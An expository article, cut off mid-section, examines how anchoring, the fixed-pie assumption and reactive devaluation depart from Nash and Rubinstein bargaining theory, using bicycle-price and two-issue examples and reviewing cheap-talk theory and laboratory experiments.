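# Anchoring, the fixed-pie assumption and reactive devaluation in negotiation

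## What bargaining theory predicts and how the three biases depart from it

In a negotiation, parties with different interests look for an agreement that leaves each of them better off than having none. Economists have long treated this as a problem of rational choice. Bargaining theory is their account of what the parties should agree on, given what each wants and what each can do without the other. Psychologists, who took up the subject in earnest in the 1960s, mostly study what people actually do, and three of their findings are hard to reconcile with the theory.

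Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate, offer or settlement to be drawn toward a number considered earlier. In a negotiation, that number is usually the first offer, meaning the first specific price or package that either party proposes. The fixed-pie assumption is the belief that the other side's interests are directly opposed to one's own, so there is only a fixed amount to divide. Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal lower because the other side offered it.

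All three biases primarily describe how people judge. Whether they also change the deals people sign is a separate, harder question. Answering it requires a benchmark, the deal the same parties would have struck without the bias. Bargaining theory provides one, though with some gaps.

### Reservation prices and the bargaining zone

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40 for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay no more than $60. Each limit is a reservation price, the worst price a party would accept before walking away. Reservation prices depend heavily on the best alternative, which is what a party will get if the negotiation ends without a deal. For example, a dealer may have promised the seller $40, while the buyer has found no other bicycle and values this one at $60.

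The range from $40 to $60 is the bargaining zone. Any price inside it is better for both the buyer and the seller than an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal. The width of the zone, $20, is the surplus they can create by trading. At $45 the seller gains $5 and the buyer $15; at $58 the seller gains $18 and the buyer $2. The gains always add up to $20, so this is a distributive negotiation, in which any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

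Nothing so far determines the price, and for years economists tended to think that nothing in the situation could. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that they attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability", and that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, left it to psychological traits outside their model.

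### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash broke with that view. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. He did not describe any haggling. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable outcome ought to meet and proved that only one outcome meets them all. In words, the conditions (axioms) are:

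- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on a deal if some other available deal is better for both.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set, they would still choose it after losing some of the deals they were not going to choose anyway.
- Independence of scale: the units in which one party's satisfaction (its "utility") appears make no difference, so doubling all of one side's numbers leaves the agreement where it was.

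The outcome that satisfies them is the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − q₁) × (u₂ − q₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' utilities from the agreement and q₁ and q₂ are what they get at an impasse. Each bracket is one party's gain from the deal.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that impasse gives each side 0 and the deal that maximises the product of their utilities gives each side 1. No available deal can then give the two sides a total above 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the (1, 1) deal would have a product greater than 1, so (1, 1) would not be the maximum. We can therefore draw a symmetrical square around all the available deals, with one edge along the line where the utilities total 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and efficiency would require the choice of (1, 1). Removing the points that are not available deals eliminates only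 alternatives that would not have been chosen, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

For the bicycle, the product is (p − 40) × (60 − p), where p is the price. It is 75 at $45, 36 at $58, and highest at $50, where it reaches 100. Nash pointed out that whenever money is a fair measure of what both sides want, each bargainer ends up with the same money profit. His axioms are open to dispute. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, though it also gives $50 for the bicycle because that case is symmetrical.

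The formula's only inputs are the two parties' limits and preferences. This matters for anchoring because a price that somebody happened to mention first does not affect the formula's result.

### Alternating offers

Nash's model leaves out the exchange of offers. Ariel Rubinstein, an economist, added it in a 1982 model, which Binmore and his co-authors set out in detail. The seller names a price. The buyer either accepts, which ends the bargaining, or refuses and names another price after a delay. They continue to take turns, with no limit on the number of rounds. A dollar gained in the next round is worth only d dollars now, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A patient bargainer has a d close to 1.

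Suppose both sides have the same d, and let x be the share of the surplus that a party can secure when it is that party's turn to propose. The other party can refuse, become the proposer one round later and secure x then, which is worth d times x today. So the proposer has to leave the other side exactly that much and can keep the rest:

x = 1 − dx, and therefore x = 1 / (1 + d).

With d = 0.9, the proposer gets 1/1.9, or 52.6%, of the surplus. A seller who moves first takes $10.53 of the $20, so the price is $50.53. If the buyer moves first, the price is $49.47. Going first is worth about a dollar, and MIT lecture notes on the model attribute this advantage to the players' impatience. If d rises to 0.99, the price when the seller moves first falls to $50.05. As the time between offers approaches zero, the price converges on Nash's $50 whoever goes first. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining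 Basics*, treats the two models as separate justifications for the same even split.

Unequal patience affects the price far more than the order of play does. If the seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.8, a seller who makes the first offer gets a share of (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), about 71%, and the price is $54.29.

Suppose the seller opens at $58, with both discount factors back at 0.9. Accepting would give the buyer a gain of $2. Refusing and countering at $49.47 would give the buyer $10.53 a round later, worth $9.47 now, so the buyer refuses. The seller then accepts the counter-offer, since holding out would bring nothing better. Opening at $58 therefore leaves the seller with a gain worth $8.53 instead of $10.53.

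The seller could announce that $58 is final, but players in the model are not bound by what they said earlier. Binmore and colleagues write that an opponent can dismiss such threats as "mere bombast" unless the player making them would benefit from carrying them out. Rubinstein's equilibrium is "subgame-perfect", which means that it does not depend on threats a player would rather not carry out. Repeating a demand does not help either, because a player who has demanded 60% in every round so far still faces an opponent who expects the equilibrium offer in the next one. Real commitments would change the outcome, but not in the opener's favour. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share at a small cost before each round and found that the advantage passed to the second mover.

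The $50.53 benchmark is unique only if money can be divided finely enough. If players can split a dollar only into whole cents and d is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, so the theory no longer predicts a single price. Binmore and colleagues judge that this is not the usual case.

Alternatives also complicate the prediction. Suppose the buyer finds an identical bicycle elsewhere for $52. The buyer's reservation price falls to $52, and Nash's formula, applied to the new zone of $40 to $52, gives $46. In Rubinstein's model with the seller moving first, the price stays at $50.53. The buyer would gain $8 by leaving and $9.47 by staying, so a threat to leave is not credible. If the rival price were $45, the seller would have to match it. In Binmore and colleagues' account, an alternative has no effect unless it beats what its owner would have got by bargaining.

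This makes it hard to measure people against one rational price. Anchoring can still be tested, because an experimenter can hold limits, alternatives and patience fixed and change only the opening number, which should not affect the price in either model. A settlement that merely differs from the equilibrium is much weaker evidence. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) notes that laboratory bargainers also depart from equilibrium out of what looks like a concern for fairness.

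### Trades across issues

Most negotiations involve more than a price. Suppose two parties, P and Q, negotiate over two issues, A and B. P values a complete win on A at 100 points and on B at 40, while Q values a complete win on A at 40 points and on B at 100. A partial win on either issue is worth a proportional number of points.

The obvious compromise is to meet in the middle on both issues. P then gets 50 points from A and 20 from B, for a total of 70, and Q also gets 70. If P instead takes all of A and Q takes all of B, each gets 100. This exchange, in which each side gets its way on the issue it values more, is called logrolling. It raises the joint gain, the total value of the agreement to both parties, from 140 points to 200. A negotiation is integrative when some possible agreements are better for both sides than others.

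An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Trading the issues is efficient, but the double compromise is not, because trading leaves both parties better off. An efficient agreement does not always produce the largest joint gain. If P gets all of A and half of B, the scores are 120 and 50, a total of only 170, but Q's score cannot rise from there without lowering P's. An efficient agreement need not be equal either. Every bicycle price between $40 and $60 is Pareto-efficient, including those near $60, which leave the buyer with little gain.

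Both bargaining models assume that each side knows the other's preferences, and both predict an efficient agreement. Nash makes efficiency an axiom, while in Rubinstein's model it follows from immediate agreement. Nash's paper also contains an early case of logrolling. Two men, Bill and Jack, own nine goods between them and have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of values, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. Most of the gain comes from differences in taste, such as for the pen, which is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Jack gets the ball although Bill values it more, because without money it is a way to increase Jack's gain slightly.

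### Private information

In Nash's model, bargainers know each other's preferences. Real bargainers usually don't, and this alone can prevent a deal that would benefit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. If the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no bargaining procedure that leaves both free to stay out can bring about every worthwhile trade, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. The seller has a reason to overstate their valuation and the buyer to understate theirs, and sometimes this leaves no price that fits both stated valuations, even though a deal would benefit both. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, then even under the best possible rules, trade happens only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's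 by at least $25. One procedure that achieves this has both sides submit a price simultaneously and split the difference if the buyer's is higher. In its equilibrium, the bicycle seller, whose limit is $40, asks $51.67 and the buyer, whose limit is $60, bids $48.33, so there is no deal. Neither has made a mistake, so an impasse does not prove bias, even when an observer who knows both limits can see that a deal was possible.

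On these assumptions, the best rules lose about 44% of the worthwhile trades but only about 16% of the possible gains, because the lost trades are the ones with the smallest gains. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped one of the impossibility result's assumptions, about how people value money, and found that efficient trade is possible if preferences do not respond too strongly to private information. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, extended the analysis to two different assets. If one party owns both, efficient trade is possible when the assets are substitutes (worth less together than the sum of their separate values) and impossible when they are complements (worth more together). If each party owns one asset, the reverse is true.

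### Where each bias contradicts the theory

Anchoring contradicts the prediction about how the parties divide the surplus. If sellers who open at $58 settle at $54 on average, while sellers with the same limits and patience who open at $52 settle at $51, the higher opening has shifted $3 from buyer to seller. Both prices lie in the bargaining zone, so both are efficient. In a pure price negotiation, anchoring reduces the parties' joint surplus only if an extreme opening drives them to an impasse. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of negotiation research by Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer (2023), mentions a milder danger, that an excessive first offer can damage trust.

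The fixed-pie assumption can prevent an efficient agreement. If P believes that Q cares about A as much as P does, P sees no reason to offer B in exchange for it, and splitting both issues looks like the best P can reasonably hope for. Both leave with 70 points when 100 was available, and both may be satisfied. The assumption can also do harm on a compatible issue, where both sides want the same outcome. A party who takes conflict for granted may "concede" something the other side never wanted, or agree to a halfway point that suits nobody. Bazerman, Curhan and colleagues (2000), in *Negotiation*, list this false belief in incompatible preferences separately from the failure to find trade-offs.

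Reactive devaluation goes against the prediction that a party will accept an offer that beats its best alternative. In Nash's and Rubinstein's models, the worth of an agreement depends on its terms, not on who proposed it. When information is private, however, the fact that the other side is offering something may be a legitimate clue to its worth. Suppose Q proposes the trade that is worth 100 points to P, and P's only other option is the double compromise at 70. If P marks the trade down to 90 because it came from Q, P still accepts and the settlement is unchanged. If P marks it down to 65, P rejects it and loses 30 points. A lower rating leads to a worse settlement only when it puts the proposal below the best alternative, so ratings alone are weak evidence about deals.

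Anchoring and the fixed-pie assumption also may not change the outcome of a negotiation. An opening price can shift a buyer's estimate of what a bicycle is worth without changing what the buyer pays, if the buyer has a firm limit or another seller to go to. Two people can start negotiating convinced that the pie is fixed and still find, by chance, a trade that benefits both.

### Where the research came from

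The idea that opponents might both get what they want is older than mathematical bargaining theory. Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management, set it out in a January 1925 talk, *Constructive Conflict* (Follett, 1925), which distinguished domination, compromise and integration. She defined integration as a solution in which "both desires have found a place", as quoted in a review in the orchestra journal Harmony (2012). Her example came from a library, where one reader wanted the window open and another wanted it shut, so they opened a window in the next room. The negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* made the story famous in 1981. It thanked Follett for the story in its acknowledgements, but Wolters Kluwer's *To Mary Parker Follett* complains that the credit is easy to miss there.

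Richard Walton and Robert McKersie gave the distinction its present names in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965). According to the Program on Negotiation's *Robert McKersie*, McKersie had asked a United Automobile Workers representative to let him sit in on internal union deliberations. The representative refused but agreed to talk him through each one afterwards. From these accounts and others, Walton and McKersie identified four "sub-processes" of negotiation, including distributive and integrative bargaining. MIT Sloan describes distributive bargaining as negotiation in which one side's gain is necessarily the other's loss.

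Social psychologists, meanwhile, were running hundreds of experiments. Bazerman and his co-authors judge the results harshly. They say that personality explained little of how negotiators behaved, that the effects of deadlines or incentives were mostly what anyone would have guessed, and that the research had no standard of rational behaviour by which to call anything an error. They were leading figures in the programme that replaced this research, so their verdict should be discounted somewhat, but their complaint about the missing standard is fair, because without one researchers could identify departures from habit or expectation but not biases.

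The standard came from two lines of work. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge by mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that usually work well but also produce predictable mistakes. Then in 1982 Howard Raiffa published *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, which Bazerman and Chugh, in *Bounded Awareness*, treat as the start of the "decision perspective" on negotiation. Game theorists had studied what two rational players would do, but Raiffa asked how to advise one negotiator whose opponent might not be rational. Good advice of this kind requires an accurate description of how people behave. Max Bazerman and Margaret Neale built on Raiffa's structure, using the psychology of error to help negotiators both enlarge the surplus and claim a good part of it.

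Researchers took anchoring from the general study of judgement, so they had to ask whether it would persist in negotiation, where an opponent argues back. They identified the fixed-pie assumption in the study of negotiation itself, once experimenters had assigned points to the issues and could see what gains the parties had missed. Reactive devaluation, for which Bazerman and colleagues cite a 1991 article by Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, is the most social of the three because it needs an adversary. For that or a similar reason, the legal scholar Robert Mnookin separated it from cognitive error. His *Why Negotiations Fail* (1993) names four barriers to agreement: strategic behaviour, conflicts between principals and their agents, cognitive error and reactive devaluation.

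Later critics objected that this programme had left out relationships and emotion, and psychologists spent much of the 1990s adding them. The experimental setting is a more persistent problem. Boothby and colleagues observe that negotiation research still often relies on simplified simulations among strangers. These simulations let the experimenter control limits and payoffs, as the theory requires, but they make the results hard to apply elsewhere.

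## When the same behaviour would be rational

Bargainers who do not know each other's limits must learn from each other's actions, including opening prices and proposals. Even a fully rational negotiator may therefore bid more after hearing a high asking price, think less of a proposal because an opponent made it, or begin by assuming that interests clash. An experiment can show bias only if its design rules out these rational explanations.

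### What an opening price can reveal

Records of ordinary sales would show a link between first offers and settlements even if first offers influenced nobody. Suppose every buyer will pay up to $60 for a bicycle, one seller will accept no less than $40 and another no less than $50, and everyone knows these limits. Nash's bargaining solution gives prices of $50 and $55. If sellers habitually open $20 above their limits, at $60 and $70, a $10 higher opening goes with a $5 higher price because the seller's limit determines both.

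Differences in quality strengthen the link between openings and settlements. If a better bicycle raises the first seller's limit to $80 and the buyer's to $100, the opening is $100 and the price is $90, both $40 higher than with the $40 seller. A correlation between openings and settlements is therefore not evidence of anchoring unless the researcher can hold limits and quality constant.

An opening offer can also change the price for good reasons. De Haan and Linde (2022), in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, point out that a buyer who values an item highly loses more if talks fail, and so has reason to open with a higher bid. A seller who hears that bid may sensibly ask for more. A seller's high opening offer may also reveal a good alternative or a willingness to risk an impasse, and a cautious buyer then makes concessions.

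The seller's opening price may even change what the item is worth to the buyer. Suppose a buyer thinks a bicycle is equally likely to be sound and worth $60 or worn and worth $40, so its expected value is $50. If owners of sound bicycles are three times as likely to ask $58 as owners of worn ones, an asking price of $58 raises the probability that this one is sound to three quarters and its expected value to $55. The buyer is then rational to raise their reservation price toward the seller's first number.

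### When costless statements carry information

The owner of a worn bicycle has no obvious reason not to ask $58 too. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that cost nothing to make, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Many asking prices are close to cheap talk, although a seller who promises to honour a price gives up the chance of getting more.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a hiring example to explain when such statements are credible. Sally knows her own ability, but the employer does not. If she would enjoy a demanding job only if she were able enough to do it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, her claim to be able carries no information. She may also want to exaggerate somewhat, but not so much that she ends up in a job she cannot handle. Vague claims can then be credible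 where precise ones are not, because any exaggeration in vague terms would have to be larger than she wants. Talk can convey more when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned.

*Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed why a buyer may admit to being keen even when haggling over one price, which looks like pure conflict. In the paper's model, each side first says whether it is keen, and then both submit sealed prices. Claiming not to be keen improves a party's bargaining position, but if both sides claim it, the negotiation may end there.

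An invented example shows how this separates buyers. Suppose a buyer who admits to being keen always gets the bicycle for $54, while one who feigns indifference gets it for $50, but only half the time. A buyer who values the bicycle at $60 expects to gain $6 by admitting it and $5 by feigning. For a buyer who values it at $56, the figures are $2 and $3. Buyers do better by admitting they are keen if they value the bicycle above $58 and by feigning indifference if they value it below that, so the seller can infer which group a buyer is in from what the buyer says, even though either remark is free to make.

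The result depends on the bargaining procedure. In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) studied a seller who listens to the buyer and then posts a price the buyer can only accept or reject. They proved that with a single good, no amount of prior talk can make either side better off in equilibrium. Under this procedure, the buyer can feign indifference without risk because the seller will name a price anyway.

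In one example, an item is worth $100, $50 or $10 to the buyer, with probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65%, and costs the seller either $40 or nothing. Without communication, the seller charges $50 whatever the cost. The buyer could propose a code in which "A" means the item is worth $100 or $10 to them and "B" means it is worth $50. On hearing A, the seller would charge $100 if the cost is $40 and $10 if it is nothing. On hearing B, the seller would charge $50 in either case. If buyers kept to the code, the seller's expected profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer who values the item at $50 gains nothing by saying B and would gain $24 on average by saying A. The seller can foresee this and ignores the message.

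Talk becomes useful again when the product comes in two versions. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a dealer with one car, either red or blue, and a buyer who does not yet know which. If the buyer names a favourite colour first, the dealer's expected profit rises from $8 to $9 and the buyer's expected gain from $0.50 to $2. Because the buyer does not know the car's colour, lying about the favourite brings no advantage.

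Experimenters cannot assume that people will reveal nothing whenever equilibrium theory predicts it. In *Competition modulates buyers' reaction to sellers' cheap talk*, Onderstal, Shalvi and Soraperra (2023) let sellers with private costs post a non-binding price before a buyer bid. In theory, the request should carry no information, but sellers with higher costs asked for more and received higher bids. The requests also raised the rate of deals by about 17 percentage points when there was little surplus to share (under 20,000 of the experiment's currency units, on a scale running up to 150,000).

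Onderstal and colleagues call the link between requests and bids anchoring, but they also note that the anchor was informative. The link is therefore doubtful evidence of bias, because a buyer who had learned that requests track costs would also respond to them. Distinguishing that rational response from a bias toward the number would require requests unrelated to costs.

Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, name three features to look for before treating a message as a signal, and apply them to round-number prices on eBay. Different types of sender should choose different messages ("sorting"), each type should have a reason to stick to its own message ("incentive compatibility"), and recipients should correctly infer the sender's type ("beliefs"). An opening price with these features can change the settlement without anyone being biased.

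### Bad news in an opponent's offer

A proposal from an opponent raises a similar problem of inference. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad for the recipient, who cannot tell which from its terms. The opponent would offer a good one with probability 0.4 and a bad one with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, once the opponent has offered it, the chance that it is good is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3.

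This may be enough to justify a refusal. If a good proposal leaves the recipient 30 points above the best alternative and a bad one leaves them 20 points below it, accepting gains 5 points on average before the recipient knows who made the proposal. Once they know the opponent made it, accepting loses 3.3 points on average. So a refusal based entirely on the proposal's source can be correct.

The discount comes from the ratio of the two probabilities. If the opponent is equally likely to offer proposals that are good or bad for the recipient, the chance that the proposal is good stays at one half and its source is irrelevant. If the opponent prefers proposals that are good for the recipient, offering them with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.4, that chance rises to two thirds, and the recipient should think more of the proposal because the opponent offered it.

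The rational discount is also smaller when the recipient knows the terms well. A recipient who has studied the proposal and is 90% sure that it is good should still be 82% sure after the opponent offers it. A recipient who is certain of its worth should not change their rating at all.

An opponent who prefers proposals that are bad for the recipient may avoid making them if the recipient would recognise them as bad and refuse. Suspicion is therefore most reasonable when the opponent knows something about the terms that the recipient does not. For example, a used-car dealer's offer of a particular car warrants more suspicion than an offer of a particular sum of money.

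In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995), the psychologist Lee Ross allowed that devaluing an adversary's offer can be defended, because when a proposal's worth is uncertain, the other side's support for it is reasonable evidence. To call the devaluation a bias, a researcher has to show that it exceeds what the evidence warrants. A lower average rating, such as those in the Stanford divestment studies, does not show this unless the researcher also establishes what the raters could reasonably have inferred.

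Anyone who believes the fixed-pie assumption should treat an opponent's offer as bad news. US Congressman Floyd Spence reasoned about the SALT arms-control talks that the Russians would accept only a treaty in their own interest, and that such a treaty could not be in America's. His first premise applies to almost any negotiator, so the conclusion depends on the second, which is the fixed-pie assumption.

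In the earlier two-issue example, a proposal from Q to take B and leave A to P would benefit both equally. If P wrongly believes that Q also values A at 100 and B at 40, the same proposal seems to leave Q 30 points worse off than splitting both issues. P may then suspect that something is wrong with A, which is a reasonable inference from a false belief about what Q wants.

Some reactive devaluation may therefore be the fixed-pie assumption measured in a different way. To treat the two as separate biases, an experimenter has to find out what participants think the other side wants, then test whether they devalue its proposals more than that belief would justify.

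### Assuming that interests are opposed

The fixed-pie assumption is often a reasonable first guess. It is true in a dispute over a single price. Even in broader negotiations, the parties may have already noticed where they want the same thing and settled those issues, which leaves a higher share of conflicting ones to negotiate. A newcomer with no information about the other side could therefore sensibly expect more conflict than agreement.

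Negotiators also have a separate reason to be cautious about revealing their priorities. Suppose P admits that A matters much more to P than B does. Q can pretend to care about A as well, and "concede" 72% of it in return for all of B. P then gets 72 points, barely more than the 70 from splitting both issues, while Q gets 111. P's honesty helped increase the joint gain, but nearly all of the increase went to Q.

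Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser give a more formal example with two goods. One type of buyer values the first at $492 and the second at $330, or $822 for both. A seller who does not know that she faces this type offers the second good alone for $306, to attract a different type of buyer, and the pair for $798. She cannot charge more for the pair, because this buyer could gain $24 by buying the second good alone. Once the buyer says he prefers the first good, the seller can stop offering the second alone and charge the full $822 for the pair.

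Across all the types in the example, the question "which do you value more?" lowers the buyer's expected gain from $15 to $11 and raises the seller's expected profit from $335 to $339. Refusing to answer may not help, because the seller can announce that she will treat silence as a preference for the first good.

In other settings, silence works. In *Bargaining and the Right to Remain Silent*, Ausubel and Deneckere (1992) analysed alternating offers in which only one side has private information. They proved that, under certain restrictions on how the parties play, if offers can follow each other quickly enough, the informed side never makes a serious offer, so it reveals nothing and leaves the other side to propose.

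Research on first offers supports the same caution. *When your anchor sinks your boat* (2017) describes work by Loschelder and colleagues on opening offers that reveal compatible preferences, which the recipient can exploit. De Haan and Linde report that in a later hypothetical negotiation by the same group, participants who had to state their most important issue with their opening offer lost the advantage of going first.

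Mutual distrust can also sustain itself. Farrell and Rabin note that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality. If Q expects P to ignore any statement about Q's priorities, Q has no reason to make the statement truthful, and P is then right to ignore it. They find this "babbling" implausible when people share a language and have no reason to lie. Negotiators often have some reason to lie, so two rational parties could split both issues and leave 60 points of joint gain unclaimed. An inefficient agreement therefore does not prove that either party believed the pie was fixed.

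Even a reasonable initial assumption should change with the evidence. Suppose P begins 80% sure that Q's priorities are the same as P's own. Q then gives way easily on A and fights hard over B. If Q would behave like this with probability 0.2 when their priorities are the same and 0.7 when they differ, P's confidence should fall to 53%. A second, independent episode of the same kind should bring it down to 25%. Q might be bluffing, which would bring the two probabilities closer together and slow the change, but P can still learn from Q's behaviour as long as they differ. A negotiator who remains 80% sure after many such episodes is making an error.

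### Ruling out the rational explanations

**Plainly random anchors.** A number that participants know to be random carries no information about anyone's limit or an item's quality. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2019), 316 people each generated a price by rolling a ten-sided die twice. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro in the random price was associated with only two cents more in the lowest acceptable price, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

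Ioannidis and colleagues also pooled earlier experiments with real payments. Anchors that participants could have mistaken for information had a sizeable effect, and clearly uninformative ones had none. The uninformative anchors came from only two papers, including their own, so the contrast is less secure than it might seem from the number of participants. They suspect that people are misled into thinking the number is relevant, which would still be an error, but one about where the number came from.

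De Haan and Linde did find that random numbers affected prices in a bargaining task. Sellers with private costs said whether their price would be above or below a number between 0 and 1,100, then made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. For some sellers, a computer drew the number at random. For others, the buyer chose it, or a person who shared the buyer's profits did, with or without knowing what the good was worth. Each extra point in a random number raised the seller's price by about 0.22 points.

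Numbers chosen by people on the buyer's side did not have a weaker effect than other numbers, and those from informed people did not have a stronger effect than those from uninformed people. This favours anchoring over inference, but the experiment had only about 30 sellers for each source, so it could have missed a large difference. Buyers' and sellers' profits did not differ significantly between the versions, so the evidence for an effect on offers is better than the evidence for an effect on profits.

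Participants who have a table showing exactly what each agreement is worth have no reason to infer its value from who proposed it. Rating the same agreement lower when it comes from an opponent is then hard to defend, at least if the question concerns only the agreement's value. Refusals are harder to interpret, because an opponent who has offered this much may be willing to offer more. A final offer gives the clearest test, because the recipient can only accept or lose it. Even then, participants may refuse an advantageous offer because they think it unfair, so their responses have to be compared with responses to identical terms from another source.

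Giving participants a table of their own payoffs does not fully isolate anchoring. They know what a deal is worth to them but not the other side's limit, and an opening offer may be a clue to that limit, so being influenced by it may be rational. To rule this out, the experimenter has to reveal both limits or make the opening offer random.

**Sources with no hostile interest.** The Bayesian discount applies only if the proposer prefers proposals that are bad for the recipient. To test whether it explains lower ratings, experimenters can attribute the same text to an opponent, an ally or a neutral party. If ratings fall only for the opponent, participants may be inferring from the opponent's motives that the proposal is bad for them. Such an inference cannot explain an equal drop for the neutral party, provided that participants believe the party is neutral.

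A negotiator may tell an opponent that a proposal is worthless in order to get a better one. A confidential rating removes that motive, especially if participants also know that it will not affect any later offer. Privacy also matters when testing for the fixed-pie assumption, because negotiators who hide their own priorities may still understand the other side's. An experimenter can privately ask each negotiator to estimate the other side's payoffs, pay them for accuracy, and repeat the question after the other side has revealed some information. The change between the two estimates measures how much each negotiator learned, whatever agreement they reach.

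## Experiments that vary the opening offer

Experimenters can avoid the main problem with sales records by randomly assigning people different opening prices. The seller's limit and the quality of the goods are then the same whatever the opening price. Recipients may still reasonably infer something from that price, so these experiments are better evidence that first offers have an effect than that the effect is a mistake.

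### From valuations to sale prices

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had students and professional estate agents tour a house and appraise it. Participants read different listing prices for the house, and both students and agents valued it more highly when the listing price was higher. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, cite the result as evidence that people who know a market can still be influenced by an anchor. They also point out that relying on a listing price is usually reasonable, because it often reflects what a house is worth. An agent who had just inspected the house presumably needed that clue less than a student did, but it had some value for both.

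A later experiment with agents and students, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% for the agents. The index is the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the difference between the anchors they saw, so it is 0% if people ignore the anchor and 100% if their estimates move one for one with it. At 67%, a listing price $30,000 higher would raise the average valuation by about $20,000.

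Appraisers in such experiments face no penalty for a wrong estimate, and nobody argues with them. Orr and Guthrie describe a 1999 experiment by William Bottom and Paul Paese in which pairs of MBA students negotiated the sale of a used truck. Each buyer received a tip beforehand that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 from someone else. Every pair reached agreement, at average prices of $18,110, $18,742 and $19,733 respectively. Raising the figure in the tip by $5,000 therefore raised the average price by $1,623, an index of about 32%.

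This effect on real settlements is large, but it is poor evidence of bias because the tip concerned the seller's best alternative, which a rational buyer should consider. In Nash's bargaining solution, a seller whose alternative improves by $5,000 gets $2,500 more, so buyers who believed the tip had good reason to pay more.

A less relevant number had a weaker effect. Orr and Guthrie also describe an experiment in which Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie asked insurance professionals for the most an insurer should pay a student with broken ribs and a broken arm. Some read that the driver's policy covered up to $150,000, and others read $500,000. Nobody recommended paying the full limit. The average maximum was $51,111 in the first group and $79,352 in the second, but the medians were $50,000 and $60,000, which suggests that a minority of high figures produced much of the gap. Another of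 their experiments with insurers found no significant effect.

### Moving first in the sale of a plant

In *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001), participants played the buyer or the seller of a pharmaceutical plant and negotiated only its price. In all three experiments, whichever side made the first offer got the better price. First offers also strongly predicted the settlement. *First offers in negotiations* (Oesch and Galinsky) reports that first offers explained more than half the variation in outcomes when experienced managers negotiated.

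The advantage of moving first is stronger evidence than the correlation between the size of the opening offer and the settlement, because the experimenters decided who would open. Oesch and Galinsky note that outside the laboratory, negotiators with better alternatives are more likely to go first, and they could expect better prices anyway. The correlation is harder to interpret because negotiators chose their own figures, and a person who opens boldly may also concede slowly.

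The first mover also has an advantage in Rubinstein's model, but it should be tiny in a classroom exercise, where negotiators lose very little by talking for another round. However, the recipients did not know the other side's limit, so they could still have learned something from the opening offer.

Galinsky and Mussweiler also found that the first mover's advantage disappeared when the recipient focused on information that did not fit the offer, such as the other side's alternatives or limit, or the recipient's own target. For example, a buyer who hears a $58 asking price for a bicycle could ask what the seller would do if the talks failed. If the seller would sell it to a dealer for $40, then $58 no longer seems like the natural starting point.

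The experimenters tried this defence because it fits the theory that anchors work by directing attention. It also fits two simpler explanations. Thinking about a limit gives the buyer a second number, which may act as a rival anchor, and it reminds the buyer of facts that should matter anyway according to bargaining theory. The experiments show that the effect of a first offer depends on what the recipient is thinking about, but they do not establish why.

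### How an opening could shift a counteroffer

The oldest explanation of anchoring is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. In an experiment that Orr and Guthrie recount, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune rigged to land on 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, then asked them to estimate the actual percentage. The average estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

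On this account, people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose a buyer thinks any price between $42 and $52 would be fair for a bicycle. The buyer stops at $52 when adjusting down from an opening offer of $58, but at $42 when adjusting up from $30. The opening offer changes the buyer's estimate of a fair price because it determines which end of the plausible range the buyer reaches first.

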